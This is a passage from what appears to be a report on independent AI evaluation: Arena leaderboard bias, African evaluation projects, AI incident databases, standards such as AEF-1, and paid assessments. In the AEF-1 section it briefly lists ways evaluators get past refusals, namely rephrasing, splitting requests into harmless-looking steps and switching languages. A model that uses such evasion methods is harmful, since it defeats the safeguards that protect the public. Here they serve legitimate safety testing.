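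In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose which result became public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. If random error typically moves a rating by about 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, which is a small advantage but can change the order of closely ranked models. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

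The study also found large differences in access to data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers can train on these questions and votes. In the researchers' experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment did not measure how much any company gained from the data.

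The operator, LMArena, disputed several of the paper's figures, including its count of open models. It said that any developer could submit multiple versions, and that it had published its policy on pre-release testing in 2024. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. These replies address the charge of secrecy better than the charge of bias, because a public rule can still favour companies that can afford to build 27 versions. New votes after release would gradually correct a lucky rating, but only if the company released the same model that received it. Meta had advertised Llama 4 with the rating of an experimental version, adapted for conversation, that differed from the model it released.

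Both sides had commercial interests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the operator has since begun selling evaluations to developers. Fuller public records of the private tests would have let readers settle more of the dispute for themselves.

### When a tool changes hands

An open tool or the service that hosts it can also change owners. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open. Evaluators often load test questions directly from the site, as two of the basic examples in Inspect's documentation do. Hugging Face also co-hosts the EvalEval Coalition. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and releases its own models, so evaluators may now depend on a company to deliver their test questions while they assess its models.

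If the UK institute stopped developing Inspect or handed it to a company, users could keep the last open version, alter it and publish the result under another name, which programmers call a fork. A new owner couldn't withdraw the permission that Inspect's MIT licence had already given for that version.

The licence doesn't require the owner to fix bugs, release future versions on the same terms or keep a website running. It also doesn't cover test questions that someone else has published under a different licence. A fork needs its own maintainers, and Arcadia's difficulties suggest that it could be hard to pay them. Evaluators can reduce the risk by storing dated copies of the code and the questions, if the licences allow it.

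### Free tools without computing power or model access

Free software removes only one of the costs of evaluation. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, that show what else evaluators need. Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers who designs a test and who controls the computing, data, money and models it requires. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits its setting, and independence is whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

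The twelve projects fall into five groups:

| Role of African participants | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the test and controlled its resources | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
| Designed the test but used resources that providers could withdraw | Lelapa, Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Contributed tasks or annotation to tests that others ran | Kenya's two joint exercises | Minimal or none |
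| Supplied data, or had no documented role | Barcelona ultrasound study, Georgia Tech medical study | Not assessed |
| Reviewed evidence or criticised a test without running models | Qhala, Rwanda higher-education review | In their analysis only |

Researchers led by the Kenyan company Qhala used only open documents to criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for relying on expert opinion over stronger evidence and neglecting tropical diseases. They needed no computing power or access to models. But they could only propose an alternative based on clinical guidelines, and didn't run it.

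Projects that ran models needed more resources, but not always a lot more. SAfriSenti, a South African project with no outside funding, used university computers and paid cloud services to test existing language models on tweets in five languages. Uganda's Sunbird used a grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors. Both teams controlled their methods and published freely. SAfriSenti's reliance on volunteers limited its scale, and Sunbird would need another grant to continue.

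Teams that tested commercial models, or relied on credits from technology companies, had less control. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI to test models including OpenAI's own, and several of its authors worked for the company. IrokoBench combined support from five short-term sources. None of the support programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed offers long-term access that renews automatically, so an evaluator with free software and a good set of questions can still lose the ability to run the test. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

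A lack of computing power wasn't always the obstacle. The Barcelona study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single standard graphics card, but researchers in Spain did all the training and analysis, while the African hospitals collected the images. More free software or hardware alone wouldn't have changed that division of work. The partners would also have had to agree to share the design and analysis, and the hospitals would have needed staff with the time and skills to do them.

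Control over scoring also affects the quality of results. In the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff who read Kiswahili were well placed to notice such errors but didn't control the scoring. Open code would help only if those staff could also see the individual answers and get the scorer corrected.

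Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the study's link between control of resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control during the funded period, but treat credits from a provider as only partly under its control. Someone more worried about donors' influence might rate Sunbird lower. The projects' timing is a firmer limit on what they could achieve. None documents access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

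## Databases of AI incidents

Incident databases need little access to models, but they need people with time to read news reports, court filings and other public documents. The AI Incident Database was inspired by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of software flaws, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

### From a court filing to a public record

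In a bankruptcy case, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the case to illustrate several of its rules.

Anyone can submit a report of such an event through a web form. The submitter enters the source's address, title, author, date and full text, and marks the report as an incident or an "issue", meaning a hazard that hasn't yet led to a specific harmful event. An editor then checks that the source describes a particular event, that an AI system helped cause it, and that it did harm or nearly did.

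The editor judges causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The motion qualifies because its errors reached a court and burdened the parties. If the firm had caught them in a private draft, the editor would normally leave the case out. The rules also exclude benchmark failures and unexploited security weaknesses, unless the harm spreads beyond the test, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. The database therefore omits many of the warning signs that evaluators look for before a model is released.

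Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the incident. Ten newspaper articles about the motion would count as ten reports of one incident, and a later apology or court sanction would go into the same record. Otherwise, one heavily reported mistake would look like many separate mistakes.

Editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and date the incident from the court filing rather than a later article. Four fields record the AI's developer, the organisation that used it, those harmed and the systems involved. Editors pair specific names with general classes, such as Sullivan & Cromwell with "law firms", so users can find similar cases elsewhere. They must not guess the developer of an undisclosed tool, for example from a list of the law firm's clients. They don't investigate the event themselves, so titles often include words such as "allegedly".

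Users of the AI Incident Database can search the text, browse incidents by company or type of system, and download the complete database. They can also read the sources behind an entry and reach a different conclusion from the editor's. The database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* describes a form that companies involved in an incident can use to add their own account.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the database. It asks the public for donations and publishes its tax filings. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, and several of its engineers work on the project. Sean McGregor is both the database's executive director and a director at the institute, so the two organizations aren't fully separate.

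The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in 2024. By July 2026, the top three entries on its list of contributors accounted for 1,151 new incidents. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had contributed 902 of them, and anonymous submitters 156. The site lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors. Paying a few editors costs little compared with testing frontier models, but the database needs editors every year, and losing one could slow it considerably.

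### Automated monitoring at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software for most of this editorial work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.

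According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model first discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If the software has labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, the label changes to "hazard". Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and record details such as the country and the severity of the harm.

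This method covers far more news than two editors could read. In April 2026, the monitor listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD. Its total isn't comparable with that of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards. The monitor may also list an event again when articles about it appear more than four days later. The OECD doesn't verify the articles. Its methodology page gives the average number of daily additions as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

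The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service processes the data. All the language models in the version of the method that the OECD described in 2025 came from OpenAI. The OECD therefore used OpenAI's products to help decide whether events involving OpenAI counted as incidents. There is no evidence that the models favoured the company, and the OECD could check by having another developer's model classify a sample of the same articles.

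Anyone can read the monitor under the OECD's terms and conditions, but the rights to the underlying articles stay with their owners. Outsiders can't submit cases that the news missed until the OECD opens a submission process, which it was still developing in 2025.

The monitor is better suited to tracking media attention than to measuring harm. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the number of incidents can rise even as their share falls. For example, if incidents went from 100 of 1,000 AI news events one year to 150 of 3,000 the next, their share would fall from 10% to 5% while their number grew by half.

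### Members-only sharing at MITRE

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs the CVE list, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 for organisations that don't want to publicise their security failures. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the data. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), organisations become members by contributing incidents from their own systems, and members can see protected, anonymised reports from others.

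Participants gain entry by contributing information rather than paying a fee. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed the system with industry partners. But the center has also invited companies to contribute money and expertise to the wider project, according to its *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024).

| Database | Operator | Support | Who may contribute | Who may read |
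|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Donations and help from the Digital Safety Research Institute | Anyone, subject to editing | Anyone, with a full download |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | News outlets, indirectly | Anyone, under the OECD's terms |
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Industry partners' money and expertise | Anyone | Accepted members |

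Incident reports can be much more useful when they are confidential. If an attacker tricks a bank's AI assistant into revealing customer records, the bank might publicly admit only to a "security incident", because details could help other attackers or support a lawsuit. A confidential report in MITRE's format can include the affected AI components, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack. The format builds on STIX, a standard format for exchanging data on cyber threats, so other banks' security teams could use the report to look for the same attack on their own systems.

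Outsiders can't check whether a company left an embarrassing cause out of these reports or whether MITRE misclassified the event. Because the reports are anonymous, even members may be unable to see that the same company keeps making the same mistake. Joining is also harder for small evaluators. A university group that tests models but doesn't operate an AI service may have no incident of its own to exchange for membership, whereas a large bank or technology company probably will.

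### Why a candid company can look worse

Voluntary reporting also makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two AI companies have the same number of users and each has 100 incidents in a year. If one reports 80 of them and the other reports 20, the more open company looks four times as dangerous in the database, although the two are equally safe.

The second company could be much less safe and still look safer. If it had 300 incidents, it would report only 60, and it would need more than 400 to exceed the first company's published total of 80. If customers or investors rely on these totals, they punish the company that reports more and give it a reason to report less next year.

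Dividing each total by the company's reporting rate would correct the comparison (80 ÷ 0.8 and 20 ÷ 0.2 both equal 100), but outsiders rarely know the rate. An auditor with access to internal records could estimate it. If the auditor drew 50 incidents at random from a company's logs and found 10 of them in the public database, the company would be reporting about 20% of its logged incidents. The true rate would be lower if the company had missed some incidents.

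Even if every incident were reported, the counts wouldn't be enough to compare companies' safety, because a company with ten times as many users could have more incidents but a lower risk per user. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses.

When a database relies on news reports, companies no longer decide what enters it, but journalists' choices about what to cover still skew it. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It probably misses more of the harm that happens inside private organisations or through routine administration. A country may have few entries because few reporters there cover AI.

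Incident reports can be more candid when they go to someone other than the company's customers or the authority that could punish it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises reporting AI incidents to an independent outside organisation, such as a government agency or professional association.

### Aviation separates the payer from the recipient

Since the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying in the US, has paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, while the space agency NASA has run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA can't suspend a pilot's licence, and it removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

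The FAA's rules generally prevent it from using the reports to punish people, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. Pilots therefore have a reason to report, and researchers can read the results without submitting reports themselves. MITRE offers members information in return for their reports, but doesn't give outsiders comparable access.

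The aviation reporting system also shows that a regulator can pay for a database without controlling the raw reports. This arrangement would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, but perhaps only one company has a model with a particular ability, so removing the company's name might not hide its identity. Public reports would have to leave out more technical detail, which would make them less useful. Aviation reporting is also largely voluntary, so its counts have the same selection problem as those of AI databases.

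A database can still lose its funding when the payer is separate from the recipient. The FAA could cut the budget, and the CVE list shows how disruptive losing a single payer could be.

### How the CVE list nearly lost its funding

CVE gives each known software flaw a public identifier, so that security teams and the makers of their tools know they are referring to the same one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE to run CVE. In April 2025, their $57.8 million contract reached its end date without a confirmed extension. MITRE said the existing list would stay online but it would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

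CISA extended MITRE's contract for the CVE programme by 11 months at the last minute, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports. Members of the programme's board had meanwhile announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the programme's reliance on a single government sponsor. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database.

The extension was due to end in March 2026, but the crisis didn't recur. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. Her unnamed sources say CVE appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. CISA says publicly that the programme is fully funded. But even board members can't see the new contract, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. Users therefore have to take much of the assurance on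 trust.

A planned amendment to the annual US defence bill would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law, DiMolfetta reported in June (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). That could make the programme harder to abandon, though a legal duty doesn't guarantee enough money to carry it out. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

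The programme has had to adapt to a growing workload. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the programme published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September and that AI has contributed to the increase. CISA issued a plan that month to improve the quality of the records. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that the plan wouldn't help with the growing share of entries that lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of progress but didn't publish the results. Some experts have questioned whether CISA should continue to run CVE after cuts to the agency's budget.

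The AI Incident Database has some protection against a similar crisis, because anyone with a full download could keep the existing records available if the Responsible AI Collaborative ran out of money. But someone would still have to pay editors to add new incidents. Neither the OECD's monitor nor MITRE's reports could fully replace the editors' work, since the monitor relies on news coverage without verifying it and most independent evaluators can't read MITRE's reports.

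## Guidance documents and technical standards

Guidance documents advise evaluators on how to test AI systems for failures, while technical standards set agreed requirements that outsiders can check. Certification is a statement, usually from an outside firm, that an organisation meets those requirements. For example, guidance might recommend that testers record the instructions they gave a model. A standard would require that record from anyone who claims to follow it, and a certifier would ask to see it.

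A certificate covers only what the standard requires. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, such as assessing risks and deciding who is responsible for them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained certification. Certification means an auditor found the required procedures in place, but a company could have all of them and still release a model with a dangerous fault.

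Requirements for testing the models themselves took longer to appear. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no standards for the quality or legitimacy of general-purpose AI evaluations, even though the EU's AI Act included a duty to evaluate the riskiest of these models.

### Free documents and documents for sale

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Taxpayers paid for it, and anyone can download it. US law gives no copyright to the work of federal employees, so evaluators can generally copy and adapt NIST's own text.

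The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the actions it suggests under "measure", which include documenting the metrics an organisation considered but didn't use and justifying any decision to leave a known risk unmeasured. These records could help an outsider notice that a company had dropped a test with unfavourable results, but the framework is voluntary, so companies don't have to keep them.

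Governments have since published free advice for evaluators. The July 2026 document from NAAIMES links to NIST's draft evaluation guidance, AI 800-2. UK AISI, the British institute that develops Inspect, pointed readers to companion articles by other members of the network. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. When time, computing power or access is limited, France's institute advises evaluators to start with the decision their results are meant to inform. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on who should count as qualified and independent.

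Because governments fund these documents, changes in policy can affect them. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has refocused its work on the science of measurement. Its members may do that work well, but evaluators who wanted guidance on a different subject can't require governments to produce it.

ISO funds its work partly by selling copies of its standards. It has charged roughly 200 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001, normally licensed to a single user. The free preview includes the scope and definitions but not most of the requirements. The price is trivial for Anthropic, but a five-person evaluator that needed ten such standards for each employee would pay about 10,000 francs. That would be a noticeable expense for a group like Arcadia Impact, which had to appeal to donors for $50,000.

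ISO's other main income is the annual fees of its members, the national standards bodies, which also sell copies of the standards. The money pays for staff who organise committees, edit drafts and track revisions, but ISO doesn't pay the experts who write the standards. Sales income comes from many buyers, so no single buyer can threaten to withdraw it over an unwelcome clause, as a government or large donor could with its funding.

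Selling standards raises much more money for some subjects than for others. Almost any company that uses AI might buy a standard on managing it, and 5,000 copies at 200 francs would bring in 1 million francs. A standard for testing frontier models before release might interest 50 organisations, and selling each a copy at the same price would bring in 10,000 francs. A body that relied on sales alone would have little reason to write the testing standard.

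Selling standards causes a different problem when a law relies on them. Kalkar and colleagues find that many US bills on independent verification refer to the lack of AI standards and rely on existing federal, state and international guidance. If a law accepted compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of good practice, a rejected job applicant would have to buy the standard to find out what the employer should have done. Connecticut's pilot programme avoids this because its IVOs will assess systems against standards that the state sets.

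### The EU ruling on public access

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the problem in a case about four European standards, three on toy safety and one on testing coated objects for nickel. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, the European standards body that sold them. The General Court, a lower court, agreed with the Commission in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P).

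The four documents were harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product meeting it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. Manufacturers may usually prove compliance in another way, but the Court of Justice noted that this can be burdensome, so an optional standard can have much the same effect as a compulsory one. The Court had held in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law, and in this case it reasoned that people must be able to read the law to know their rights and duties, and to check whether a product complies. EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, and the Court found that there was such an interest.

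The ruling doesn't create a general right to free standards. It concerned requests for documents that the Commission holds, and the Court didn't decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection. It also doesn't cover international standards that the EU has never harmonised, so ISO can still charge for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC have opposed applying the ruling to European standards that contain ISO or IEC text, and sued the Commission in the General Court over this in late 2024.

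The AI Act uses the same system. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing standards for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Court's reasoning applies to each standard once the Commission has published a reference to it, but not to earlier drafts. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first draft written for the Act, on quality management, for public comment, and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

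To save time, the European standards bodies allowed themselves to skip the usual final vote and publish a standard once its public draft has been approved by vote. This gives national bodies one fewer chance to object. If no suitable standards are produced, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which would be free to read because they would be legislation. A separate code of practice, also free to read, covers the most capable general-purpose models.

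### Who can afford to write a standard

A free copy lets people read a standard but doesn't let them help write it. At ISO, a national standards body or a committee usually proposes a subject. If enough countries support the proposal and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. The committee's member countries comment, and the group revises the text until the committee thinks it has consensus. The draft then goes to all of ISO's national members for comments and a vote. If they approve it with technical changes, they vote again on a final version. The process often takes about three years.

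Each country has one vote. At the main vote, a draft needs support from at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If only participating members vote, a draft with 20 votes in favour and 10 against fails because a third of the votes are negative. A minority can therefore block a draft, but only if it persuades several national bodies. A multinational company can send employees to the national committees of every country where it has an office, while a small evaluator may struggle to attend one.

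Attendance is expensive mainly because it takes so much time. An expert who gives one day a week for three years, with six weeks off each year, spends about 138 days on the standard. At $500 a day, that costs the employer $69,000 before travel and any national committee fees. A company that will have to comply can treat this as a business expense. A group that relies on short-term support, like the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, could lose its funding before the committee voted.

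Adan and colleagues distinguish between people who set the framework of an evaluation, such as what counts as harm, and people who contribute material within it. This distinction is also useful for standards. A consumer group that comments on a nearly finished draft can improve a clause, but the people who wrote the outline two years earlier have probably already decided which risks the standard covers.

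Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted the members of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI in January 2025. Of the 143 people it identified, 55% (about 79) worked for companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13) represented civil society.

These figures count participants but don't measure their influence. National bodies cast the formal votes, and some of the 143 may have said little. The figures also don't link anyone's employer to a particular clause. Consultants are hard to classify because they might advise an AI developer one month and its customers the next. The imbalance still matters because people who attend every meeting can shape a draft long before a vote. The EU pays for some consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups to take part, but they can't vote on the final text.

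The standards bodies reply that companies' expertise is necessary. An engineer who runs an AI system knows which records it keeps and which tests would interrupt the service, so a committee without engineers might demand something impossible or useless. ISO also considers a committee to have reached consensus only when no important interest group still opposes the text on a substantial issue after the committee has tried to resolve the objections, so a simple majority isn't enough. Companies that have agreed to a requirement are also more likely to follow it when no law requires it.

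This is a good argument for consulting companies about whether a requirement can work, but a less convincing one for consulting them about how strict it should be. If a committee had to choose between five and 20 days of testing before a model's release, the developers would know most about how a delay would hurt their business, but they would also have a reason to prefer the shorter period. Committees that decide by consensus tend to choose a number that every member can already accept.

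Everyone involved may also lack expertise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A committee that standardized a method now could oblige evaluators to keep using it after researchers had found a better one.

### AEF-1

A small group of evaluators can act faster than an international committee. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist, and it is free to read. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote the conditions for their own work. National bodies have not voted on AEF-1, and evaluators fill in the checklist themselves instead of a certifier.

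According to Adan and colleagues' summary, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. With open-ended access, the evaluator can choose new questions based on earlier answers. If a model refuses 50 dangerous requests, for example, the evaluator can rephrase them, split them into harmless-looking steps or try another language. An evaluator restricted to an agreed list of requests would have to stop at 50 refusals and might report that the model was safe.

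AEF-1's conditions on computing power and time support the same kind of testing, because exploring and repeating tests takes both. Evaluators also need analytic autonomy, the freedom to choose an evaluation's scope, methods and presentation. Under the transparency conditions, they explain how they did the work and publish their checklist answers, so readers can see which conditions the evaluation did not meet.

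The conflict-of-interest rules bar the assessed company from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. People who hold equity in the company must step aside from its evaluation. The evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts, and the checklist includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. The employment question is in the present tense, so someone who left the company last week, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well. *PNAS*, for example,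 counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Evaluators can also disclose more than the checklist requires, as METR did when its own disclosures told Bak-Coleman about the job talks. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover a job offer or, in another of his examples, a sister's shares in the company. But an evaluator with something to hide could answer every specific question accurately and decide that any other conflict wasn't relevant. A few questions about past work, job offers and relatives would make such omissions harder.

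Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have stricter rules on competitors for their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

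The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter partly closes this gap for embedded evaluators by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though a small investment might still be allowed. The letter also calls on companies to embed several evaluators and let them report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the pressure created by an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and better questions about conflicts of interest wouldn't change that. Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who already have enough access for their work to be assessed. A group that no company will admit can use AEF-1 to describe the access it lacks, but not to obtain that access.

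### The companies' guidance

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, published its report on outside assessments in August 2025, four months before AEF-1. The report says that prescribed standards don't yet exist, and it groups outside assessments by purpose.

In a "confirmation" assessment, outsiders check the developer's own work. They might repeat a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz on viruses measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. They can also review the argument for releasing the model based on the results. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this last kind of review relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

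In a "robustness" assessment, the assessor chooses different methods from the developer's or tries to break through the model's safeguards. "Supplementation" means that outsiders help the developer with its internal testing, for example by designing a biology test that its own staff couldn't, which makes them closer to contractors than critics. A company that says it used outside assessors may mean any of these, so readers need to know which.

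The Frontier Model Forum values independent judgement, and its warnings about weak evidence are useful to any evaluator. It also accepts open-ended assessments by company employees if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that tested the model and built its safeguards. Those employees would not qualify as independent evaluators under this report's definition or under AEF-1.

| Matter | AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum |
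|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended queries, ideally the model's internals | Depends on the purpose, with only the minimum information necessary |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Developer chooses when and how deeply to involve assessors |
| Scope and methods | Evaluator decides | Assessor chooses methods in open-ended tests, but works within the developer's framework when confirming results |
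| Publication | Evaluator decides how to present results | Rules for sharing findings remain future work |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluator discloses them, and shareholders step aside | Independent judgement expected, but no disclosure checklist |

The companies have a reasonable case for limiting access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and an outside evaluator with poor security makes theft easier. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. But what counts as the "minimum information necessary" depends on who decides, and an evaluator often has to see several irrelevant documents before it can tell which one matters.

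The two documents also lead to different judgements of SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra. Four days is far less than the time AEF-1 describes as often necessary, but it could be enough under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance if OpenAI thought the test would produce a meaningful result.

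## Assessment for a fee

Under AEF-1, evaluators should have enough time to do a thorough job, but in a fee-based assessment they get the time the client agrees to pay for. The client is usually the company being assessed, though a customer or a public agency can also hire an evaluator.

### From contract to report

A company about to release a coding model might hire a testing firm to find out whether the model could break into a business's computer network. They first agree on the scope, meaning which questions the testers will try to answer and which version of the model they will test. The client has more influence at this step than at any later one. If it asks only about the finished product, the testers won't see how the model behaves without its safeguards, and their report could be accurate but still miss the main danger.

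The price depends largely on staff time. At an assumed rate of $2,000 per tester per day, four testers working for 15 days would cost $120,000, excluding computing power. If the price is fixed and the testers notice something strange on the last day, the testing firm would bear the cost of another week of work, $40,000 at the same rate. If the firm charges by the day, the client decides whether to pay for the extra week, and it may not want to learn more just before a release.

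The firm then chooses its testers, sometimes with the client's approval. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve each team member in many of the assessments it announced in November 2026, and can choose which employees the assessors speak to. Companies have a reason to vet outsiders who will see trade secrets, but a company with a veto could also keep out the specialist who found the most faults last time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes another measure under discussion, which would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make a small firm more dependent on each client, because it has few other testers to send elsewhere.

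Next, the client supplies the model and any documents the testers need. If these arrive five days late and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose a third of their 15 days. If the client updates the model halfway through, the testers must repeat their early work or report results from two versions.

The client usually comments on a draft of the report. It can correct errors and point out trade secrets, but it can also ask for gentler wording. For example, it might prefer "the model failed to break into most test networks" to "the model broke into three of ten test networks", though both describe the same result. Evaluators can feel this pressure even when they aren't paid. METR took no fee when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Reuters reports that the two groups edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response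 to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

The contract determines who besides the company may read the firm's final report. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but much of the evidence about a model's dangers may be confidential.

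Apollo Research has clearer rules for its four-month assessment at OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. Without terms like these, a client could keep the whole report private or quote only its most flattering sentence.

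### Specialist testers, leaderboards, certifiers and consultancies

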